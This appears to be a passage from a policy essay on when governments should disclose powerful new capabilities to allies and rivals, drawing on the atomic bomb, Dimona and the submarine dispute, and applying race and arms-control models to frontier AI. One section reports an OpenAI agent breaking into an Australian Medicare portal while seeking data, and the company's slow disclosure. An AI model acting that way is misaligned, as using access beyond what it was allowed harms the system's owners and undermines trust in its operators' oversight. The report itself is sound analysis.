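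France's relations with Australia stayed bad until Australian voters replaced Morrison's government in May 2022. In June the new prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a €555 million settlement with Naval Group, and in July he visited Macron in Paris. The money compensated the company for the end of its contract, so Australia would have owed something even if it had given a year's warning.

The United States and Australia had kept the same secret, yet France forgave the United States months before it forgave Australia. This is consistent with a false assurance doing more harm than silence, since the United States had no contract with France and had not signed the August statement. But Australia had also cancelled the order, and France needed the United States far more than it needed Australia, so we can't tell from this case how much of the anger was about secrecy rather than the loss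 of the submarine contract.

### Australia and OpenAI's late email

In 2026, Albanese was the one who had not been told, this time by a company. OpenAI had kept quiet about an incident in June, when its agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while looking for figures on medicine spending. The dates in the table come from emails that the government tabled in parliament in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

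| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
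| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. He also objected that OpenAI had reported the breach to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since August validating and investigating the facts. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the government expected reports to be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

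The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. If he did, failing to tell Marles at the meeting would be much harder to excuse than a slow investigation.

Australia caused some of the delay itself. Nine of the 92 days passed after OpenAI's email had arrived, while the agency checked the flaw and reported it up to ministers. The government was also in no hurry to tell the public. On 18 September, shortly before officials complained of late notice, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. This would give the government some control over when the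 breach was announced.

The breach did little harm. Marles called its impact "relatively minor" when the government announced it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia had not lost a submarine contract or had its foreign policy undone, so the effect of the notice is fairly easy to separate from the effect of material harm. Much of the anger was about the notice itself, but Australia was already quarrelling with American AI companies over copyright, and any government would object to a foreign agent in its computers.

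Australia then moved to change its rules. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose heavy penalties and to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Developers would have to report cyber incidents and cases where their systems misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament in October that they would welcome such a duty, and conceded that reporting was still voluntary. Once there is a deadline, Australia will be able to infer much more from a developer missing it than it can now from a slow report, which could have almost any explanation.

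Punishing a late report may discourage developers from reporting at all. Services Australia appears not to have noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote, so it might never have found out if the company had said nothing. A developer that expects fury whenever it reports late, and thinks discovery is unlikely, has more reason to stay silent permanently. The Australian review seems to address this problem, since HeadTopics reports that companies which report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

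### Israel's reactor

From the late 1950s, Israel built a nuclear reactor near the town of Dimona with French help and without telling the United States. When American officials asked about the site in 1960, an Israeli official told them it was a textile plant. By December, American intelligence had identified it as a reactor. The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, then told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research, and in 1961 he told President John F. Kennedy much the same. Israel is widely believed to have had its first nuclear weapons by 1967.

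By the reasoning above, this should have been ruinous, because Israel had combined silence with a false denial and a misleading assurance. Kennedy did stop taking Israel's word about Dimona. In 1963 he demanded regular inspections and warned Israel's leaders that American support would be in serious jeopardy if the United States could not get reliable information about the site. American scientists visited several times between 1961 and 1969, but their Israeli hosts controlled what they saw.

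Yet the alliance grew closer. Kennedy himself agreed to sell Israel anti-aircraft missiles in 1962, and in 1968 President Lyndon Johnson agreed to sell it Phantom fighter jets. Historians generally think that Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding in September 1969 that the United States would stop pressing Israel about the bomb, and Israel would neither test one nor declare that it had one.

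One explanation is that the Americans had more to gain from cooperating. If mutual cooperation in the stag hunt is worth 8 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, a government needs trust of only 2/7 (about 0.29) to cooperate, so one whose trust has dropped to 0.40 still cooperates. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria, and Israel looked like a more valuable partner after it defeated both in 1967. Support for Israel among American voters and in Congress also made a break politically damaging for any president.

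American officials may also have distrusted everything Israel told them about Dimona and still been confident that it would not side with Moscow. A single probability that Israel is "cooperative" cannot represent both beliefs.

Washington's behaviour after 1960 is therefore a poor guide to how much trust it had lost. The same is true of allies that depend on American AI models. Britain kept working with Washington and the developers after September 2026, but it had few good alternatives and might have done so even if its trust had not recovered.

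## What did secrecy about the atomic bomb do to relations between states?

The effects of secrecy on allies and rivals are better documented for the atomic bomb than for Israel's reactor, because the officials who decided whom to tell wrote down their reasons and many of those papers are now public. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain worked on the bomb together and hid it from the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. They told Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, nothing about it until 13 days before an American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima, and by then he had learned far more from his spies than his allies ever told him.

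### The Quebec Agreement

President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed in Quebec on 19 August 1943 to pool their work on the bomb. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information about it to third parties "except by mutual consent". Because the Americans were paying for most of the factories, Britain let the president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

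The rule on third parties protected each partner from the other's carelessness. It also meant that both leaders had to agree before either approached Moscow, so Churchill, the more reluctant of the two, could block any approach.

The rule soon caused trouble over France. In November 1944 Hans von Halban, a physicist who had fled France in 1940 and joined the British project, visited his old colleague Frédéric Joliot-Curie in newly liberated Paris and told him a little about the work. The British had approved the trip, partly because they had made patent agreements with the French scientists earlier in the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, considered it a breach of the Quebec Agreement.

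### Bohr's case for telling Moscow early

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had helped explain nuclear fission, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. The British told him about the atomic bomb project, and he went on to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He soon began to worry about relations between the allies after the war.

Bohr thought the American and British lead could not last. In a letter of 22 May 1944, he reminded Churchill that physicists everywhere had understood the principles before the war and that the project had needed less effort than might have been expected, though he added that decisions belonged to statesmen (Bohr (1944), *Bohr Letter to Churchill*). He expected production to get easier still, until any large industrial country could manage it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes a memorandum of 3 July 1944 warning that a temporary advantage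 might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security" unless governments agreed in time on how to control the new materials.

Control would require inspectors in every large factory, including military ones, and Bohr knew how hard this would be for the Soviet government to accept. He hoped it might agree if its allies consulted it early and offered it a share in the industrial uses of atomic energy.

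His argument depended on timing. In March 1945 he wrote that an approach after a long delay might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation could be expected to accept. A proposal for inspections that would sound like an invitation while a country was still trying to build a bomb would sound like a threat if that country had just used one.

Bohr thought the governments could begin by asking one another what each would do if the possibilities physicists already knew about came true. He did not want to give away any designs. He expected the talks to reveal intentions, since each government could judge the others' sincerity by the concessions they were ready to make. This resembles Kydd's idea that a state can earn trust by taking a risk that an exploitative state would avoid.

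The plan had weaknesses. If Roosevelt's envoy had asked even a hypothetical question about atomic weapons, Stalin would have learned that the Americans expected to build them. Bohr also thought that an understanding could "hardly fail to result" once governments had considered the consequences of refusing. That was optimistic about the Soviet Union, where the secret police controlled much of what citizens could say and whom they could meet.

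### Hyde Park

Churchill met Bohr in May 1944. The meeting went so badly that Bohr could hardly speak, according to a 1964 lecture by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos (edited by Meade, 2023, in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr in late August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

A few weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the project with a view to international control. Their short record of the conversation is dated 18 September, though one of Churchill's secretaries noted on the British copy that it was "actually 19th". In the last paragraph, they also ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". That paragraph appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys"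 Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) but is missing from the version the State Department printed with Churchill's letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

The two leaders had rejected something Bohr never proposed. As Oppenheimer pointed out, Bohr wanted somebody with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin, not to the whole world. Others close to the project also misunderstood him. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, thought that Bohr favoured disclosing the bomb immediately, using it to threaten Germany, and keeping it under American and British control after the war, though Bohr's view on postwar control was almost the opposite.

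Secrecy made such mistakes harder to correct. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) describes a White House meeting on 22 September at which Roosevelt wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court judge who had introduced Bohr, had found out about the bomb. Bush partly shared Bohr's worry. He feared that working too closely with Britain alone might seriously damage relations with Russia, but he couldn't say so because Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, was in the room. Three days later he told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the president had gone far towards settling post-war cooperation with Britain without asking the Americans who had studied the subject, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

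The arrangement also depended on very few people. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, no responsible American official had an authenticated copy of the Hyde Park paper, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs. Harry Truman, his vice president, learned the full scope of the project only on 25 April, nearly two weeks after he became president. That day, Stimson (1945) warned Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that the United States almost certainly could not keep its exclusive position indefinitely.

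### What to tell Stalin

Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb's future. On 31 May Oppenheimer suggested that countries exchange information freely about peaceful uses of atomic energy. General George Marshall, the head of the army, proposed inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the Nuclear Museum. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, objected that Stalin would then ask to join the partnership. The committee preferred to stay ahead in production while trying to improve relations with Moscow by other means.

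Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), a group of scientists in Chicago, argued in *The Franck Report* on 11 June that the way the world first learned of the bomb could decide whether anyone would trust the United States to help abolish it. They feared that a sudden attack on a Japanese city would shock both the Russians and friendlier countries. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance that was then becoming a permanent organisation.

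The same report contains a good argument for saying nothing. Franck and colleagues wrote that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start by neither using nor demonstrating the bomb, leaving other countries to guess, without knowing "that the 'thing does work'". They thought that once competitors had seen a bomb explode, they could overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. The case for secrecy therefore weakened sharply once the United States decided to use the bomb, since the explosion would prove that it worked.

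Four scientists who advised the Interim Committee took a position between Bohr's and Byrnes's. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 16 June 1945) supported military use but proposed that the United States first inform Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, and invite their suggestions on cooperation. On 21 June the committee decided that Truman should mention the weapon to Stalin when they met in July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

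Stimson explained the plan to British and Canadian officials on 4 July, at the meeting where Britain gave the consent that the Quebec Agreement required for using the bomb on Japan. Bundy and Makins (1945) recorded in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* that Stimson worried frankness between the three allies might suffer badly if Truman said nothing to Stalin and then used the bomb within weeks. He had advised Truman to see first how frank the Soviets were on other questions. If they were frank enough, Truman could tell Stalin about the work on atomic fission and the coming attempt to use it. Bohr had hoped that early notice would create confidence, but Stimson now wanted evidence of it first.

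At the Potsdam conference, Stimson became more doubtful. Dismayed by the repression he saw in the Soviet zone, he gave Truman a paper on 21 July, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, proposing that the United States "go slowly in any disclosures" and use its lead to press for freedom of speech in Russia. Stimson did not present this as his settled opinion, but Truman said he agreed. In Washington, the Interim Committee (1945) had received a tentative plan for international control on 19 July and put off discussing it until after the conference. Truman therefore had no agreed plan to offer even if Stalin had asked for one.

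Truman spoke to Stalin after the session on 24 July. No official record has been found, but the Office of the Historian's *Editor’s Note* collects four accounts, none of which includes the word "atomic". Truman recalled "casually" mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". Byrnes remembered Truman saying afterwards that he had told Stalin about a new bomb and the plan to use it soon. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote only of a powerful weapon. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted, and Truman told Churchill that Stalin had never asked a question.

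| Date | Source of the proposal or decision | What Moscow would hear |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill | Nothing |
| March 1945 | Bohr | That atomic weapons might become possible, with a question about how to control them |
| 16 June 1945 | Four scientific advisers | That the United States had made progress on atomic weapons and wanted ideas on cooperation |
| 4 July 1945 | Stimson | That an attempt to use atomic fission in war was coming, with further details refused for now |
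| 24 July 1945 | Truman, in person | That the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon |

Oppenheimer thought the remark was meant to spare the Americans and the British "the worst reproaches for secrecy and double-dealing". If so, its purpose was to put on record that Stalin had been told. It contained no request and nothing he could act on.

### What Stalin already knew

American secrecy had given Soviet scientists a clue. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the leading researchers were working on a weapon, and told Stalin in a letter. The Soviet Union had been receiving reports from spies in Britain since 1941, and in 1943 it started its own project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

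The best Soviet sources were inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, both passed on information about the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a detailed description of the bomb and said that a test was coming. According to the memoirs of Marshal Georgy Zhukov, Stalin told his foreign minister that evening about Truman's remark, and they talked about getting Kurchatov to speed up. Zhukov published this more than 20 years later, so the exact words are doubtful, but Stalin plainly knew about the American project.

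Stalin's spies had told him about the bomb long before Potsdam, so he already knew his allies were hiding it and could compare Truman's vague sentence with the spies' reports. The secrecy can hardly have made him trust the Americans more. But it is unclear whether he had much trust to lose or had expected to be told, since his own government was spying on its allies and hiding its weapons from them. *ATOMIC BOMB SECRET*, a September 1945 press report archived by Papers Past, said Truman felt entitled to withhold the bomb because Stalin had refused to share details of Soviet rockets, guns and tanks.

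The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August had a more visible effect on Soviet policy. Two weeks later, Stalin put the atomic project under a special committee led by Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the secret police, and gave the project priority for people and materials.

### A book for everyone and an offer to nobody

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government published a technical history of the project by Henry Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. Groves had commissioned it mainly to define what the project's scientists could now discuss and what they still had to keep secret. The Smyth Report explained how the Americans had made uranium-235 and plutonium, the explosive materials, but left out most of the bomb's design. Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies of a translation.

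Vannevar Bush had told Roosevelt in 1944 that he wanted nearly full disclosure at the end of the war. The Smyth Report gave Soviet engineers far more than Truman had given Stalin, but it did little for trust, because a book that anyone could buy did not show how the United States regarded the Soviet Union in particular.

By September Stimson had reversed his advice. He now believed demanding freedom of speech in return for cooperation would only cause resentment. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September (Stimson, 1945), proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British. It could offer to stop work on the bomb and lock away the ones it had if Britain and the Soviet Union also renounced the weapon and all three agreed that none would use one without the others' consent.

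Stimson started from Bohr's premise that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb. He cared less about whether this took four years or 20 than about whether the Soviets would be cooperative partners by then. If the Americans kept negotiating about other matters with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he expected the Soviets to grow more suspicious and work harder to catch up. "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," he wrote. He admitted that his proposal gambled on Soviet good faith and might let Moscow produce bombs a little sooner, but he thought the alternative riskier.

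That sentence is the weakest part of the memorandum. An exploitative partner may simply take what it is offered, and Stimson had no evidence that trusting Stalin would make him trustworthy. The offer was more careful than the maxim, because the United States would halt only if the Soviet Union and Britain did too.

The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, and Robert Patterson, who was taking over from Stimson at the War Department, supported it in writing. But Truman and Byrnes preferred Bush's plan for talks among many countries at the United Nations. Stimson had warned against this because he thought the Soviets would not take such talks seriously. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's publications office, Byrnes liked the plan partly because it delayed substantive talks with Moscow.

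Oppenheimer recalled that when Byrnes finally raised the subject in Moscow in December, he was afraid the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb. They asked nothing, and agreed to set up a UN commission. In June 1946 the United States presented the commission with a plan under which it would keep its bombs until international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first. Neither side gave way, and the talks ended without an agreement.

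### The ally shut out

Secrecy also damaged relations with Britain, and this effect is easier to trace. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt had promised that full collaboration would continue after the war until both countries agreed to end it. Late in 1945, officials drafted a new agreement to replace the Quebec terms. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, banned sharing important atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

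The executive branch had kept both wartime agreements secret from most members of Congress. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have pressed for the law if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. Congress was also reacting to a spy scandal. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with evidence of atomic espionage, and in March 1946 the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the joint project. These cases made Congress fear that secrets shared with Britain would reach Moscow.

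Leading senators were furious when they learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and Britain gave up the veto in January 1948. By then a handful of British ministers had decided, without telling most of the cabinet, to build a British bomb. They had several reasons, including national prestige, but the McMahon Act had also removed any chance of relying on the Americans. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958.

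### The test that Moscow did not announce

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. Five days later, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust. The Americans alerted the British, who collected their own samples, and scientists concluded that the dust came from a bomb. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The Soviet news agency replied that the country had been doing large-scale blasting for construction, and that it had had the secret of the bomb since 1947.

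The Soviet test came a little over four years after the first American one, so Stimson's lower estimate and the Franck Report's had both been about right. American intelligence had estimated that summer that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, which was far too late. In January 1950 Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. He was responding to the Soviet bomb itself, and there is little sign that a warning from Moscow would have changed his mind.

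### Would candour have eased the arms race?

Historians who think the Americans lost an opportunity rely mainly on American and British papers. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), used the Hyde Park record to argue that Roosevelt deliberately kept the bomb from Stalin for its postwar diplomatic value. Gar Alperovitz has argued that Truman's advisers saw the bomb as a means of pressure. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reproduces some of the evidence, including Stimson's diary entries from May 1945. In them, Stimson compared American advantages over Moscow, including the bomb, to a "royal straight flush" and called the bomb a "master card". That month, Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to delay meeting Stalin until after the first test.

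Some historians read these entries differently from Alperovitz. Barton Bernstein accepts that officials expected diplomatic benefits, but treats them as a bonus to the main aim of ending the war. Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, who agree on little else, deny that Truman timed the conference to intimidate the Soviets. Even on Alperovitz's reading, the diaries are evidence about American motives, not about how Stalin would have responded to a different policy.

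Historians needed Soviet sources to judge whether openness would have changed Stalin's plans, and many became available only around the end of the Soviet Union. David Holloway drew on them in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and concluded that Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb if Roosevelt or Truman had followed Bohr's advice. Stalin had started his project during the alliance, and he saw the American bomb as a threat to the balance of power, however tactfully the United States handled it. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko similarly doubt that the two sides could have agreed on international control, given Soviet espionage and mutual distrust.

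The failed talks of 1946 arguably don't test Bohr's idea, because he had predicted that an approach made after the bomb existed would look like coercion. Nobody tried an earlier one, so his claim can't be checked. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said that nothing he knew about Stalin's behaviour offered "any shred of hope". He still thought that following Bohr's advice might have cured the Americans of their delusions about how well secrecy worked.

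Holloway's side has the stronger argument that candour would not have prevented a Soviet bomb. The Soviet project was under way, the spies were in place, and Hiroshima would have given Stalin enough reason to hurry. It is much harder to say whether early notice would have made later limits on the weapons easier to negotiate. Early notice would have given away little, because Stalin already knew most of what Bohr wanted to tell him. But Roosevelt and Churchill had to decide without knowing how much he knew.

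### Limits of the comparison with AI

Because the bomb belonged to governments, Roosevelt and Churchill could decide together who would be told about it, and anyone who told Stalin without permission was committing a serious crime. Most frontier AI models belong to competing private developers. A rule that two governments must both consent before either tells anyone else would not cover a company that neither of them controls.

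Bohr also had more time. He made his case a year before the first test, and the American monopoly then lasted four years, long enough for two attempts at negotiation. Mythos Preview went from internal deployment to announcement in six weeks, which is barely enough time for heads of government to arrange a first meeting.

Almost nobody used an atomic bomb, and a country that learned about one early could do little to protect its cities. A released AI model, by contrast, may have millions of users, including people in the governments that worry about it, and those governments can use early access for defence.

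A stolen AI model could also be used sooner than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, which took another four years. A thief with a model's weights would need only the computers to run it. Dust from Kazakhstan revealed the Soviet test within a week, but a model that runs only inside its developer's data centres releases nothing that an aircraft could collect.

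## Should a rival government be told?

An American official deciding whether to tell China about an unreleased model would worry that China might use the news against the United States, a worry that hardly arises with Britain. Chinese officials would have the same worry about the United States if a Chinese laboratory were ahead. A rival here means a government that might use an advantage in AI to threaten or attack the government that told it about the model.

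### What a rival could do with the news

If Washington tells Beijing that a new American model can break into a company network without human help, Chinese developers learn that this is possible. A description of the training methods would help them far more, but Beijing doesn't need one to protect its hospitals. Washington can therefore give a useful warning without revealing the methods.

Notice could also help spies and saboteurs, who would learn that a finished file of weights exists and roughly how long it has existed. How much it would help them depends on the developer's plans. If several dozen companies are about to get access, as with Mythos Preview, the rival will probably hear about the model within weeks anyway. If the developer means to keep the model internal for a year, the rival might learn of a target it would otherwise have missed.

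A rival that learns it is behind may also hurry and take less care. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race where they could develop AI safely or unsafely. Participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. General appetite for risk explained little of the participants' behaviour, and their early choices and reactions to the opponent mattered more.

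This is a reasonable argument against telling a rival about a model that would otherwise stay secret for a long time. It is weaker for a model close to release, since the rival will soon find out that it is behind. It also depends on whether the rival is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, a dramatic private warning from Washington could help start a race, even if it was meant to calm one, though a plain notice about software flaws probably wouldn't.

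### Capabilities that stop working once revealed

Some military capabilities depend on a weakness that the other side doesn't know about. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a cyberattack may stop working once the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. A state that hides one can't use it to deter anyone. If the state only claims to have it, the adversary may not believe the claim, and if the state proves that it does, the adversary may learn how to respond.

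Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state's choice to reveal a capability depends mainly on whether it has other ways to do the same job and whether the adversary can easily respond.

| | Adversary can respond easily | Adversary will respond slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no other way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on how long the response will take |
| The state has other ways to do the job | Depends on how much the loss would matter | Reveal |

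During the Cold War, the United States first concealed and later revealed its ability to track Soviet submarines. It kept this ability secret in the 1960s because it had few other ways to get early warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure quickly. A spy ring led by John Walker, who served in the US Navy, gave the secret away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles so their submarines could stay near home, where they were easier to protect.

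By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the ability and believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew they needed them. Navy leaders began to discuss it openly in Congress. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long recalls a former policymaker who said the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" and convince them it was too high to climb. Long thinks this worked fairly well, though an American official's memory is weaker evidence of what Moscow concluded than of what Washington intended.

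Long also distinguishes between war, crisis and peacetime. In a major war, a state will use the capabilities it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make the adversary back down, but the adversary may fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks revealing a capability is most useful in long peacetime competitions, where it can change what the adversary decides to build.

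The software flaws that an AI model finds lose their value to an attacker once others know about them and can repair them. Giving Beijing a list would therefore hurt an intelligence agency that hoped to exploit the flaws, but it would help a government that mainly wants banks everywhere to install repairs, because Chinese and American banks use some of the same software. Mythos also stopped being unique once the public could use the comparable GPT-5.5, so by Green and Long's test, hiding its abilities would no longer protect much.

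Telling a rival what a system can do doesn't require revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes this point about Green and Long's theory. A navy might reveal that it can hit ships from a given distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Similarly, a developer could share its test results with a rival government without revealing its methods.

States have sometimes gone further and lied about the details. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and allegedly fed them false information about how the aircraft worked. Such deception may protect a weapon, but a government can't use its notices about AI to mislead a rival if it wants the rival to believe them.

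### When openness invites an attack

A rival government has good reason to check what it is told, but checking can reveal more than the other government wants to show. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

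Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If the delay between cheating and its consequences is ignored, the first state keeps the agreement when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the watching state can withdraw. G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

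With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, the right-hand side is 7, and the watching state has to notice cheating at least 62.5% of the time. If any monitoring that caught more than half of all cheating also revealed the location of every important military base, the monitored state would be too exposed, and no level of monitoring would suit both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that the two sides could always find an agreement if monitoring revealed only whether the state was arming.

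In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to fear that the United States would use what inspectors saw in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which each country's spies could count without permission.

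An AI model is harder to count than a battleship because the computers that train it can also run ordinary business software. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about cyber weapons, which are difficult to limit without inspections because they resemble civilian technology. Their theory suggests that inspections would pose less of a security risk in a country with a free press and sites owned by civilian firms, a description that fits the United States better than China. But American intelligence agencies also use frontier models, so a Chinese inspector looking for an undisclosed model might come across military secrets.

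All of this counts more against intrusive inspection than against telling the rival, because a one-page notice that a model exists doesn't give anyone access to a data centre. But the rival may not believe the notice, and the checks that would convince it are the ones Coe and Vaynman warn about in their theory.

### The race model

In an influential model, knowing more about a rival can make disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions. The team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins.

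Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by d. The leader takes as many precautions as it can while still winning, so its safety is the follower's plus d. The follower cuts its safety until winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which happens when its safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. Together, these conditions make the leader's safety d/e, up to a maximum of 1.

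With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the follower abandons all precautions. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the danger disappears, so in this model making two governments less hostile can reduce the risk as much as lengthening the leader's lead.

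The summary of *Racing to the Precipice* calls it surprising that information increases the risk. To see where the increase comes from, suppose each of the two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, with all values equally likely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, interprets this maximum as how hard it is to build the AI compared with making it fully safe. A higher maximum means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Working out each team's best choice under full enmity gives these averages.

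| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster, maximum 1 | Chance of disaster, maximum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | Half the maximum | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half the winner's capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The winner's lead, up to 1 | 67% | 42% |

A developer that has tested its model already knows roughly what it can do, so advance notice moves the race from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. This does not change the average risk when the maximum is 1, but raises it from 33% to 42% when the maximum is 2. When the maximum is 1 and enmity is only 0.5, notice even lowers the average risk, from 56% to 42%. Most of the danger that information adds in the table comes from teams learning about their own capabilities, which keeping secrets from rivals will not prevent.

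The model also lets each team choose only once, so neither can react to what the other does. Two later models let competitors watch each other over time, and in both, a delay in seeing what a rival is doing can make racing worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), competitors can keep to a safe pace, and each knows that breaking away will set off a race once the others notice. Suppose a developer gains 1 point a month by racing in secret and loses 5 in the race that follows discovery. It would cheat if the others took six months to notice, but not if they took three. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. However short the delay is, a race is still possible, because a competitor that expects everyone else to race will race too.

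*Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that competitors who learn of each other's progress late may race forever, or continue for a while past the point where fully informed competitors would have stopped. Doubt about whether rivals are rational does more damage, because the paper's model may then have no outcome in which firms stop in time.

These results concern companies, which can't attack each other's data centres as governments can, so applying them to governments takes some care. They suggest that regular notice is more useful than a single announcement, because a rival told once that it is behind can only hurry, while regular notice also lets it match the other side's restraint.

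### Wars that better information might prevent

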